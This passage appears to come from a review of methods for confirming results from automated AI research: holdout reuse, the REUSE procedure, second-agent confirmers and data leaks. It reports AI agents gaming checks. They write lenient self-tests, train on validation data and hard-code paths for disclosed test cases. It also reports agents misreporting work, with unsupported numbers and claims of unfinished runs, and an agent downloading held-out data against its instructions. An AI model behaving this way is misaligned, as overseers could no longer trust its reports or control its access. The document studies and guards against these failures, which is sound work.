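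In 38 of 41 cases, the rebuilt model matched the original to within 5% on the validation set. The three failures were on the two image-classification datasets. Agents that received an empty prompt did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the short prompts had carried over what the search found. One prompt for a sentiment classifier listed a standard pretrained model, a learning rate, a batch size and a few other settings.

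Bertran, Roth and Wu then told the searching agent only whether each model had beaten the best so far, instead of giving it a score. On all eight datasets, the agent did as well as it had with full scores, or slightly better. It evidently needed only coarse feedback, because it was mostly choosing between methods that differed by a lot.

One-bit feedback also makes the bound usable. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, about 14 million sequences of answers are possible up to the seventh improvement, so with 5,000 test items the true accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of the measured accuracy. A tighter version of the bound gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification tasks. Accuracy on the validation set actually differed from accuracy on an untouched holdout by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

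Finally, they provoked overfitting to see whether short prompts would expose it. They told agents to maximize the validation score by any means and let them read the individual validation examples. On some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The agents began training on the validation examples. Of 102 new best results, 38 had a validation score more than 10% better than the score on the untouched holdout. Fresh agents with 128-token prompts fell more than 5% short of the original validation score in all 38 cases, a sensitivity of 100%. They also fell that far short in 6 of the other 64 cases, a specificity of 91%.

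Together, these experiments suggest why ordinary reuse often does little harm. An agent may see hundreds of scores, but most of the information in them never reaches the final method. A prompt that names an optimizer and a batch size can hold little information about the quirks of 5,000 particular test items. Overfitting by training on those items requires much more information, so a fresh agent that has only the prompt cannot reproduce it.

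The evidence that the test detects small amounts of overfitting is weaker. A rebuilt model with 89.3% accuracy would count as matching an original with 94%, and many published improvements are smaller than that difference. The overfitting that the test did detect was blatant, because the agents had trained on the test items. Nobody knows how well short prompts would expose a search that had inflated its score by one or two points.

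The formal bound is also much weaker for prompts than for one-bit feedback. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt tested on 5,000 items has a margin of about 20 points. Bertran, Roth and Wu therefore treat prompt length as a rough measure of complexity and claim no guarantee from it. They also point out that a language model may remember parts of a public test set from its training, so a short prompt could draw on information that its length does not reflect.

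Their result may not carry over to smaller datasets either. A false finding can have a short description, such as "the drug works only in women over 60". Short descriptions prevent overfitting only when there is enough data for the number of claims the agent could have made. By Li and Long's formula, choosing among 1,024 claims can inflate a score by up to 5.9 points with 1,000 test items and by up to 13 points with 200.

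### REUSE

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a procedure for testing the changes an agent makes as it improves a system step by step. In each round, the agent proposes up to K changes to the current system. REUSE tests the changed versions on the same evaluation set in every round, and either promotes one to become the current system or rejects them all. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − alpha, every promotion in the entire run is a real improvement.

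The guarantee depends on two assumptions. First, the evaluation set is independent of everything that shapes the search at the start, including the development data and the initial system. Second, once the search begins, the agent learns nothing from the evaluation set except which changes REUSE promoted, so it never sees a score from that set. It can freely use scores from separate development data.

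REUSE compares a candidate with the current system on pass/fail tasks using a paired sign test, which ignores the tasks that both pass or both fail. Let M be the number of remaining tasks and W the number of those that the candidate passes. If the candidate is no better than the current system, it passes each of these tasks with a probability of at most one half. The p-value is therefore the probability of at least W heads in M tosses of a fair coin.

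The sign test is valid for a candidate that the agent chose without looking at the evaluation set. REUSE meets this condition by considering every possible history of decisions. If someone had written out a particular history in advance, such as "promote the third candidate in round 2 and reject everything else", the agent's next candidates would follow from it without any further use of the evaluation set. REUSE corrects for all the comparisons that could arise under any history, including those that never happen. In round t, after p promotions, the error budget for each comparison is

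alpha × w_t × v_p / (C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)).

C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p promotion rounds from the t−1 earlier rounds. The weights w_t = 1 / (t(t+1)) and v_p = 1 / ((p+1)(p+2)) divide alpha among the possible rounds and promotion counts. Each set of weights sums to 1, as in the earlier scheme for an endless series of tests.

For example, suppose a search is in round 10, with two earlier promotions, eight candidates per round and an alpha of 0.05. Multiplying alpha by the weights 1/110 and 1/12 leaves 0.000038 for this round and promotion count. The two promotions could have come in any of 36 pairs of rounds, with any of 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of winners, so there are 2,304 possible histories. Each history leads to eight new candidates, for a total of 18,432 comparisons. Dividing 0.000038 by 18,432 gives a budget of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ per comparison.

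By default, REUSE allocates half of this to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. Suppose the evaluation set has 2,000 tasks, and the candidate and the current system differ on 200 of them. The candidate must win at least 143 of those, a net gain of 4.3 points. In a single test at 0.05, it would need only 113 wins, or 1.3 points. Some of this strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of promotion rules, a suitably designed search could almost certainly force a false promotion unless the threshold rises at a similar rate.

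### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public dataset for predicting the type of forest on a patch of land. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes to a classifier. The researchers ran every promotion rule 30 times with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples and 30 times with 10,000. They measured the real effect of each promotion on a further 50,000 examples that no method could use, and called a promotion false if accuracy on those examples did not rise.

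The table gives results for the smaller evaluation set. Best-of-K promotes the candidate with the largest measured gain, as long as that gain is above zero. The last column shows how much the evaluation set overstated the final gain.

| Promotion rule | Promotions in 30 runs | False promotions | Real final gain (points) | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 390 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
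| Each test at 0.05 | 193 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni for 1,600 tests | 38 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

Nearly a fifth of best-of-K's promotions were false, but its final classifier was as good as REUSE's. With 10,000 examples, best-of-K made 71 false promotions and REUSE again made none, and each gained 7.19 points. Best-of-K's overstatement fell to 0.15 points.

Adaptive reuse probably caused few of the 75 false promotions. Best-of-K accepts any positive difference, even a single extra correct answer, so a useless change would often pass on fresh data too, especially when it is the best of eight. The two rules in the middle of the table also reused the evaluation set and showed its scores to the agent. Testing each candidate at 0.05 still produced only four false promotions, and the Bonferroni correction produced none, although neither corrects for adaptivity.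 Most of the false promotions therefore came from the lack of a proper threshold. This agrees with Bertran, Roth and Wu's finding that ordinary searches extract little information from the data they reuse.

REUSE also had an advantage that the table does not show. It screened candidates on 20,000 development examples before testing any on the evaluation set, while the other rules relied on feedback from the evaluation set. In a later set of ten runs, REUSE used the evaluation set only about four times per run, which kept the threshold from becoming very strict. If the agent submits one candidate at a time, the budget for a fourth test after three promotions is 0.000125, about 60,000 times the budget in the round-10 example. A variant that tested a candidate in every round also made no false promotions, but with 2,000 evaluation examples it promoted only one change per run. Researchers with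 little development data can expect results closer to this variant's.

### False steps and real progress

A system can improve substantially even when many of the changes it accepts don't help, because those changes usually do little harm. With the 2,000-example evaluation set, the most harmful change that best-of-K promoted lowered accuracy by 0.89 points, while the average run gained 7 points. A rule that accepts every apparent gain also accepts most of the real ones, and a few large gains can outweigh many small losses.

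For an engineering gain, the final system's performance is what matters. A developer who wants a better forest classifier loses little if two or three of its 13 accepted changes do nothing, although they make the system more complicated. A check by Sun and colleagues supports this. When they removed the final test from REUSE in ten runs with deliberately weak screening, the agents made six false promotions, but the final classifiers were not significantly worse than those from runs with the test.

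A scientific claim is usually about a particular change. A paper that listed all 13 changes from an average best-of-K run as improvements would be wrong about two or three of them, and other researchers might build on the wrong ones. For such a paper, the false promotions matter more than the final score. Karpathy's test of 20 changes on a larger model was evidence that the changes helped together, but it did not show which ones did.

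Reuse is also a bigger problem when the claimed effect is small. An overstatement of 0.43 points hardly changes the meaning of a 7-point gain, but it could account for all of a claimed 0.3-point advantage. Researchers comparing two good methods often care about differences that small, so they have more reason to avoid reusing confirmation data than a developer looking for large gains.

REUSE protects individual claims but can prove only a small part of the total gain. In the ten later runs, the classifiers improved by 6.4 points on average, while the lower bound REUSE could guarantee averaged 0.7 points. A team that needs to certify only the finished system can get a more precise answer by setting aside a second holdout and using it once, after the search ends. If the final and original systems differ on 200 of 2,000 fresh tasks, 113 wins would be enough to show that the final system is better.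 If the team wants to publish the individual changes as findings, it can remove them from the final system one at a time and test each removal on fresh data, correcting for the number of changes.

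## Confirmation by a second agent

A fresh holdout protects a claim against luck, but someone still has to run the right test and report the result correctly. An explorer that tests its own claim may skip part of the plan or copy a number from the wrong file. Researchers can instead give the test to a confirmer, a second agent that had no part in the search.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, measured how common such faults are. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to their own published or recent papers. Nine AI agents each attempted every follow-up and submitted a paper with its code and logs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra graded the 135 submissions against conditions that the scientists had set and the agents had seen. No submission met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted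 the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper reported work that the agent had not completed. In 23, the agent had used held-out data during development, which made that data part of the search.

Few of the false numbers seem to have been invented. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 256 numbers from 18 of these submissions and found 53 results without proper support. Of those 53 values, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. For example, one paper reported a standard deviation as an error rate, and another reported a single seed's result as the average of three.

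### When an agent checks its own work

The agents had chances to find these faults themselves. Whenever an agent finished, Lee and colleagues restarted it and had it assess its own submission, stopping after five rounds or once it judged the work complete. Only one of the 135 submissions contained everything the scientists had asked for. The researchers read the records of 64 runs and found overly lenient self-checks in 58.

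In one of these runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check that all the runs had finished. The program took its list of expected runs from the launch script, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started.

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write their own tests. Seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could rewrite both its program and the tests it used to judge the program. The researchers also scored the programs in a hidden evaluation with slightly different game dynamics. In all 35 combinations of model and game, the final program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the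 model's own tests. In 15 of the 35, it did worse than random play in the hidden evaluation. GPT-5.5's program for Pong passed all the tests the model had written but lost 21–0.

Making the agents' self-written tests stricter did not solve the problem. On the game Breakout, Guo and colleagues tried forbidding any weakening of the tests, and separately tried requiring each program to beat a trivial one. Under each rule, four of six models did worse than with no rule. They then added an audit outside the agent's control, which compared each new program with the current one on hidden games and rejected it if it was clearly worse. The agent learned only whether the audit had accepted its program. All six models improved on average, with Gemini 3 Flash rising from 7.9 points to 30.0. When the agents could also see the audit scores, five of the six did worse than when they learned only the verdict,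 and the sixth did equally well.

Part of the benefit came from keeping good versions. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of proposals, the average score was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with the sealed outside audit. A rule that used the agent's own tests but kept the previous version after a rejection averaged 13.9, so the outside audit added only 1.5 points.

Outside checks of this kind are still rare in automated research. Ding and colleagues surveyed research systems and found nine that run the whole loop without people. Only one had an externally validated check inside the loop, and it predates language-model agents.

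### Reading, rerunning and rebuilding

A second agent can check the explorer's work in three ways, each of which reveals different errors. It can read the report, inspect and rerun the code, or rebuild the test from the frozen claim and apply it to new data.

| Job | Errors it can find | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report | Contradictions, missing controls, conclusions that go beyond the results | Faulty code, numbers from the wrong run, unreported tries |
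| Inspect and rerun the code | Numbers that differ from the outputs, code that differs from the description, leaked answers | Selection bias, misinterpreted results |
| Rebuild the test and apply it to new data | Bugs in the explorer's test, reliance on undocumented details, selection bias | Faults shared by the old and new data, a claim that answers the wrong question |

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) directly compares reading and running code in a study of agents that published their own research. In the study's final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions openly disclosed the limitation. Their objections were therefore almost useless for distinguishing faulty drafts from corrected ones. The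 journal's editor, also an agent, concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

When the refereeing stopped for a while, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent found leaked answers in its own submission. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

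A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. In these tests, 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones overturned the study's headline conclusion. The referees had found many real problems, but they could not tell from reading alone which ones would change the conclusion.

Other projects run such checks routinely. The review standard in *FARS* (2026), a project that generated 166 papers, calls for reviewers to compare each manuscript with its code, logs and raw outputs. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) has a model from another family rerun each study from its records before the explorer revises the paper.

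Rerunning the code cannot show that the explorer understood its results. In the 936-agent study, agents recomputed headline findings from saved outputs and reproduced every one they tested. But some agents had misread their outputs. At one point they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors (refusals by an overloaded service) as a "collapse" of self-improvement, and a rerun from the same outputs would give the same plot. A careful reader could catch some of these mistakes from the text alone. For example, 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result treated it as proof that there was no effect.

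### Why a second agent still needs fresh data

In the earlier example, an agent reported the best of 150 scores, 54%, for a method whose true pass rate was 50%. The result looks ordinary to someone reading the report. A rerun with the same seeds gives 54% again, and so does a carefully rebuilt test on the same 1,000 items. All three checks support the 54% figure because it is the correct score on the search data. Selective searches can pass review for the same reason, as most of those in Miao and colleagues' study did.

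Guo and colleagues give a general limit on what any checker can learn from the same evidence. Let d be the largest difference between the probability of any observation when a claim is true and its probability when the claim is false. Then

P(reject a true claim) + P(accept a false claim) ≥ 1 − d.

If real effects and lucky results leave nearly identical records, d might be 0.1. The two error rates then add up to at least 0.9, however many agents read the record. A confirmatory test on fresh data with alpha 0.05 and power 0.8 has error rates of 0.05 and 0.2, for a total of 0.25. A confirmer that only rereads the old record cannot get the total that low, because it has no new data.

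A rebuilt test on the old data can still reveal other faults. Bertran, Roth and Wu exposed severe overfitting this way by having fresh agents rebuild models from short prompts. Detecting small amounts of selection bias requires new data.

### Parts of independence

Two checkers are independent if a mistake by one does not make the other more likely to make the same mistake. Starting a second session separates only their working memory, so they may still share several other sources of error.

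| What the agents share | Mistake that can pass both |
|---|---|
| Context | The confirmer accepts the explorer's excuse for a suspicious result. |
| Code | A bug in the scoring script gives both agents the same wrong number. |
| Data | Both agents see the same lucky sample. |
| Underlying model | Both overlook the same kind of error because of how the model learned. |
| Instructions | Both apply the same faulty definition of success. |
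| Incentives | Their operators reward both for positive findings, so neither looks hard for a fault. |

A second agent can repeat the first agent's errors if they share code. The checking program missed four runs, and a new agent with no memory of the project would have missed them too if it had relied on that program. The new agent would have needed the original plan to notice the omission.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested whether a fresh context or a different model improves review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Each reviewer's score combined the share of errors it found with the share of its objections that were correct. Claude scored 27.1% when it reviewed the work in the original session and 28.6% in a fresh one, so clearing the context made little difference. GPT-5.4 scored about 32%, which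 was not significantly higher.

The two models found partly different errors. One fresh Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors, one GPT-5.4 review found 64, and together they found 85, or 57%. Two fresh Claude reviews together found only 64, or 43%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. They found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, and the difference was not significant. The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews may therefore have come largely from GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper outside model, did no better than Claude.

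These figures are rough. An automatic matcher identified which errors the reviewers had found, mainly from line numbers and keywords, and Song had to exclude one run because its records were of doubtful origin. The mixed pair also found a smaller share of the errors in other runs, as little as 45%.

### What shared errors cost

If each of two checkers misses a flaw with probability m, and the correlation between their misses is r, both miss it with probability

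m² + r × m × (1 − m).

With m = 0.2 and no correlation between misses, 4% of flawed claims would pass both checks. With a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%.

Adding more checkers of the same kind reduces missed flaws only slowly. If the correlation arises because some flaws are harder than others for every checker, and the difficulty follows a beta distribution, a standard model for varying probabilities, then three such checkers would all miss a flaw 8.8% of the time. It would take eight to do about as well as two independent ones.

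Song's counts imply that this correlation is about 0.3. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but both missed 65. A model from another developer was useful as a second checker here, but its misses were not independent of Claude's.

Larger comparisons support this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which according to Song covered more than 350 models, reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models that share a developer or base architecture, and between models that are individually accurate. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the link between accuracy and correlated errors holds for newer models, their reviews may become more alike as the models become more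 accurate.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 among the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. In other research, the correlations among human forecasters are usually about 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the correlation among the models may come from events that nobody could have predicted, and the models are now old. Forecasting also differs from finding bugs, so these numbers cannot be used directly in the formula above.

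Repeated reviews by one model can agree with each other without providing independent support. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times, and its four verdicts agreed on 90% of the criteria. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same rubric. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six, and the two judges agreed on only 22 of the 30. The number of submissions found to have integrity defects therefore depends partly on the judge.

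GPT-6 Astra was both a grader and one of the agents under test, and its papers had the best integrity record, with 11 of 15 passing. Claude's regrading gives some reassurance that this was not favouritism, because Claude also found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's models. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, Claude was most lenient towards papers by Anthropic's models, but the sample was too small to tell bias from chance.

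### What the confirmer should receive

The confirmer needs the frozen claim, the protocol and the confirmation data. In the earlier sycophancy example, it does not need the result of the explorer's best run, a nine-point drop in agreement with false statements.

Knowing that score could bias even an honest confirmer, because it may look for bugs only if its own result falls well short of nine points. This pushes the final number towards the explorer's. Knowing what result the explorer was aiming for, or how it explained the effect, can bias the confirmer in the same way. Song describes an earlier pilot in which reviewers could see the conclusions of previous stages and simply confirmed them.

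The explorer's transcript contains all this information, along with reasons to excuse awkward results. The transcript should go to a separate auditor, who can check how many analyses the explorer tried and whether it opened forbidden files. The confirmer can read it after recording a verdict, when it may help explain a failure.

Deciding how much of the explorer's code to share is harder. If a claim is about a particular training script, the confirmer needs that script, because a rewritten version might be a different method. The confirmer can still write its own program to score the answers. If the two agents' scoring programs disagree on a small practice set, researchers can find the fault before anyone opens the confirmation data.

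*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes a similar order for peer review. The journal or conference runs the code and produces its own account of the evidence, which reviewers see before the authors' narrative. Authors can correct the code or submit a rebuttal, but they cannot rewrite that account to make a weakness less visible.

### Human confirmers and other developers' models

Human review is expensive and has not kept up with the volume of automated research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project that generated 86 papers, of which human reviewers read only 33. At the rates Chen and colleagues reported, two hours of a human researcher's time cost as much as 75 hours of an agent's. The agents' journal paid less than four cents per review. In *Into the Unknown*, even grading with access to code and logs took only 63 hours, compared with 1,943 hours to produce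 the submissions.

Human judgement matters most for questions that cannot be reduced to a clear criterion. Lee and colleagues asked scientists to criticize AI-written follow-ups to the scientists' own papers, without knowing which agent had written each one. Among the criticisms that the rubrics covered, the automated judge agreed with all of those about whether a paper had met its goal, 83% of those about major weaknesses and 64% of those about scientific quality. The comparison used only faults that the scientists had raised, so it does not show how often the judge would find fault with good work. It does suggest that people should spend their time on whether the frozen claim is worth testing, whether the baseline is fair and what the result means.

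A strong model from another developer is a sensible default for the rest. It costs little more than a second copy of the explorer and may catch errors that the copy would miss. A weak model is a poor choice even if it comes from a different developer.

Ordinary software can do some of the checking more reliably than either model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the words around each reported number with the labels in the agent's result files. It also tests whether slightly different numbers would match equally well. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, the program accepted seven, while a language model accepted 19. On 129 results not used to tune the program, both accepted 52, of which 51 were properly supported. The program certifies only about a quarter of all reported results. Most of the others were also supported, so a number it cannot certify needs a closer look but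 is not evidence of misconduct.

If people review only the cases on which the automated checkers disagree, they will never find an error that all the checkers share. They also need to examine a random sample of the claims that passed every check. If they examine 50 and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the passed claims are wrong, provided they would have noticed any errors. Researchers can also plant known errors, as Song did, and count how often each checker misses one and how often all the checkers miss the same one.

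## How information passes between the stages

A fresh dataset and a second agent protect a claim only if the search and confirmation stages are really separate. A leak is any route by which the search comes to depend on the confirmation data, or the confirmation comes to depend on anything from the search beyond the frozen claim. After a leak, the confirmatory test still runs as planned and its report looks normal, so researchers have to look for leaks directly. The table lists the main routes in roughly the order they arise during a study.

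| Leak | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Related records in both datasets | Look for near-duplicates, then rescore without them | Keep related records together when splitting |
| Preprocessing that used all the data | Repeat it on the search data alone and compare | Compute every setting from the search data |
| Choice of results by test score | Swap the test scores and see whether the choice changes | Hide test scores until the choice is final |
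| Task description that reveals the test | Repeat the search without the revealing detail | Remove the detail and hold out a case that is hard to guess |
| Model that remembers the test | See whether it can write out other test items | Use items newer than the model |
| Access to files, websites or other agents | Read the access logs | Block access in software |
| People who rerun or select tests | Compare the published tests with a full log | Log every test and publish the failures |

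### Related records and shared preprocessing

Two datasets can share no rows and still describe the same things. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, gives an example from a project to recognize songs by the band Goose during live shows. An agent trained a classifier to judge whether two recordings were performances of the same song. The agent paired recordings and split the pairs at random between training and test sets. No pair was in both sets, but the same performance could appear in both, paired with different recordings. The classifier could therefore score well on the test by recognizing performances from the training set.

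If the pairs of performances are split at random, a performance in a test pair will almost certainly also be in the training data. The chance is 99.8% (1 − 0.2⁴) when each performance appears in five pairs and 80% of the pairs go to training. The agent had instructions to keep training and test data separate, and its report showed a clean split. With a corrected split, the classifier scored lower but could still recognize some songs.

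Copies are harder to find than shared rows. One concert may exist as an official download, an audience recording and an MP3 with the tracks cut at different points, and comparing file hashes would not match them. Even with all copies removed, two songs from the same night share a venue, a crowd and a sound mix, so a classifier might learn to recognize the night. Meiklejohn now keeps all the songs from a show on the same side of the split. How to split the data depends on the claim, and a claim about future shows needs a split by date.

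Overlap between the search data and the test data does not always change the result. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents do research under a scientist's direction. An astronomer used it to develop a model that picks out nearby galaxies from images and brightness measurements, and the agents trained 190 versions. For the final test, the researchers retrained selected versions on one part of a new sample and scored them on another. The new sample came from the same surveys as the search data, and 26.7% of the test galaxies had also been in the search data. When the researchers left those galaxies out, the ranking of the models stayed the same and their performance barely changed.

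This is plausible because the retrained models had not been fitted to any of the test galaxies, so the overlap could have affected only the choice of design. The size of an overlap also limits how much it can inflate accuracy. If a model is 10 points more accurate on familiar items, an overlap of 26.7% raises its overall accuracy by about 2.7 points. Any team that can list the overlapping records can run the same check.

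Preprocessing can leak information even when the records are unrelated. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give an extreme case in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009). They simulated 50 samples with 5,000 variables that had nothing to do with the labels, used all 50 to pick the 100 variables most correlated with the labels, and only then split the data to train and test a classifier. Its measured error averaged 3%, but its true error was 50%. Steps that ignore the labels, such as rescaling a variable by its overall average, usually do much less harm.

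Preprocessed files can also remain in storage after the split that produced them is no longer used. Meiklejohn treats any file computed from test data as test data. In *The Safeguards Have to Run* (2026), Meiklejohn reports that 1,120 computed files from two abandoned rounds of research were still in shared storage after a cleanup. A later analysis had loaded 131 of them while setting a cutoff. Removing them changed the cutoff only slightly, but nobody could have known that in advance.

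One of the project's integrity checks had missed the problem. It compared a recorded value with one recalculated from a stored baseline, and the two matched because both came from the same contaminated calculation. A better check redoes the calculation from the raw search data.

Agents that collect their own training data need further checks. *DataMaster* (2026) describes a system that blocks known benchmark pages, removes exact copies of test items and records the source of everything it collects. An audit compared 7,479 collected samples with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and found no exact or close copies. This kind of matching could still miss a thorough paraphrase.

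### Choosing results by their test scores

A research system can keep test data out of training and still use the test scores to decide which experiment to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) measured this in Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. This experiment is the basis for Shah's warning that such systems report only their best results.

They invented a task that no language model could have seen in training, working out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. From each of 20 research projects, they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test accuracy. They then made a second version of each set with only the test scores reversed, so that the experiment with the best training and validation accuracy had the worst test accuracy. Each system chose the experiment it judged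 most promising ten times from each version of each set, or 200 times per version. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same way in both versions.

| System and choice | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory chose the best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory chose the worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist v2 chose the best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
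| AI Scientist v2 chose the worst | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A careful researcher might also avoid an experiment with high validation accuracy and poor test accuracy, because the mismatch suggests a fault. So the systems' choices don't prove that they were trying to make their results look good. But the test is invalid either way, because the systems chose what to report partly by looking at the test scores.

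With only five candidates, the best score can be only slightly too high. If all five have a true accuracy of 50%, the best score is about 0.6 percentage points too high on 10,000 test items and about 1.8 points too high on 1,000.

This leak is very hard to detect from a finished paper. Luo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash audit 200 projects, half of which had selected results by test score. From the papers alone, it flagged 32% of the affected projects and 25% of the others. When it also had the logs and code, it flagged 67% and 27%. Even at those higher rates, if one project in ten had the fault, only about 22% of the flagged projects would be affected, so a flag justifies a closer look but proves little. Current models would probably do better.

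Luo and colleagues also tested whether the systems looked at the test answers. They randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling either system. Random flips can't be predicted, so a method that has not seen the answers should score no higher than about 80% or 70%. The researchers found no peeking in 40 runs, but four runs of AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97% to 100% because the system had used only part of the data or made up its own. Its papers did not always disclose this.

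### What the task description gives away

An agent can prepare for a test it has never seen if its instructions describe the test. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models speed up GPU programs. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model rewrote a program, and the software kept the new version if it ran faster on a known set of configurations, such as particular problem sizes. Gallego then ran the final program on one held-out configuration.

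The search produced 53 programs that were at least 5% faster on the known configurations, but for 16 of them (30%) the gain did not carry over to the held-out configuration. One program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the known configurations, all of which set one parameter to 2. The model had written a fast path for that value. On the held-out configuration, where the parameter was 3, the program ran at 0.90 times the original speed. Two of the 16 failures had a benign cause, which was that the original program was already close to the limit of the hardware.

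In these cases the holdout worked as intended, but three task descriptions named the held-out configuration by mistake. Four of the winning programs contained a special code path for that configuration, and they passed the final test with speedups of 4 to 16 times, which would not have made a reader suspicious.

Gallego then repeated the searches with and without the disclosure. All four special paths disappeared when the descriptions no longer named the configuration. In one case, speed on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31 to 0.68 times the original. The overall pass rate hardly changed, so the disclosure mattered only where the held-out configuration needed different code from the known ones.

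Removing the description helps only if the agent cannot guess the test. One model wrote a special path for a standard length of cryptographic code, although its instructions had not mentioned that length. Gallego recommends holding out cases that are hard to guess, such as a problem size of 1,536 rather than a power of two, or input data with a different distribution. The final test should also measure the claimed quantity. Eight programs gave correct answers on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the original, so a test of correctness alone would have passed them. The 30% figure is rough because it comes from one chip and one search for each task and model.

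Stored advice can reveal a test in the same way. Some agents consult notes from past machine-learning competitions, and *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) points out that these notes may include the winning solution to the task under test. Developers of these collections usually do not report whether they excluded the test tasks. The paper's remedy is to order the competitions by date and use only advice that the target competition could not have influenced.

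### What the model already remembers

A language model may have trained on the confirmation data before the study began, as Shin suspected in the forecasting study. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models (models that have not yet been trained to follow instructions) on 20 public benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a new question, and let it continue writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions and answers from the same benchmark that were not in the prompt. The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced both the question and the reference answer in full.

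Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. When the researchers rescored all four models with every leaked item marked wrong, ERNIE's average over the benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place to last.

This correction is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of the leaked items without remembering them. Scoring only the other items would be fairer, but it would leave just six of HumanEval's 164 problems. The test can also miss a leak, since a model may remember an answer without reproducing the question word for word. Ding and colleagues describe other ways of detecting memorized test data as noisy and contested.

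*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends placing unique random strings, called canary strings, in a new benchmark's test items to make contamination easier to detect. A model that can complete one of these strings has almost certainly trained on the benchmark.

New or altered items test memorization more directly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also compares scores on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the modified tasks. Some of the drop may be because the modified tasks were harder, so it doesn't measure memorization alone.

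Remembered answers are a problem even when researchers compare two methods on the same model. ERNIE scores 98.6% on OpenBookQA, which leaves almost no room for a method to improve the score. On a benchmark with more room, a method that only helped the model recall answers would appear to improve its reasoning.

### Access during the search

An agent can also come across the confirmation data while it works. In the second round of the Goose project, the plan reserved all 25 recordings of five songs for a final test. Only a label in a data file protected them, and Meiklejohn found that the agent had opened 22 of them in its analyses during development.

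Queen and colleagues had a similar failure when DiscoveryAgent downloaded held-out test data, against its instructions, while developing a model to predict the effects of protein mutations. A separate audit agent later traced some stored predictions to the download and identified the round when it happened. The researchers restored a copy of the project from before that round, tightened the restrictions and ran the later rounds again. They could do this only because the system had saved its complete state at every step. They also excluded a competing system, Kosmos, from the comparison because it had retrieved test labels from the internet.

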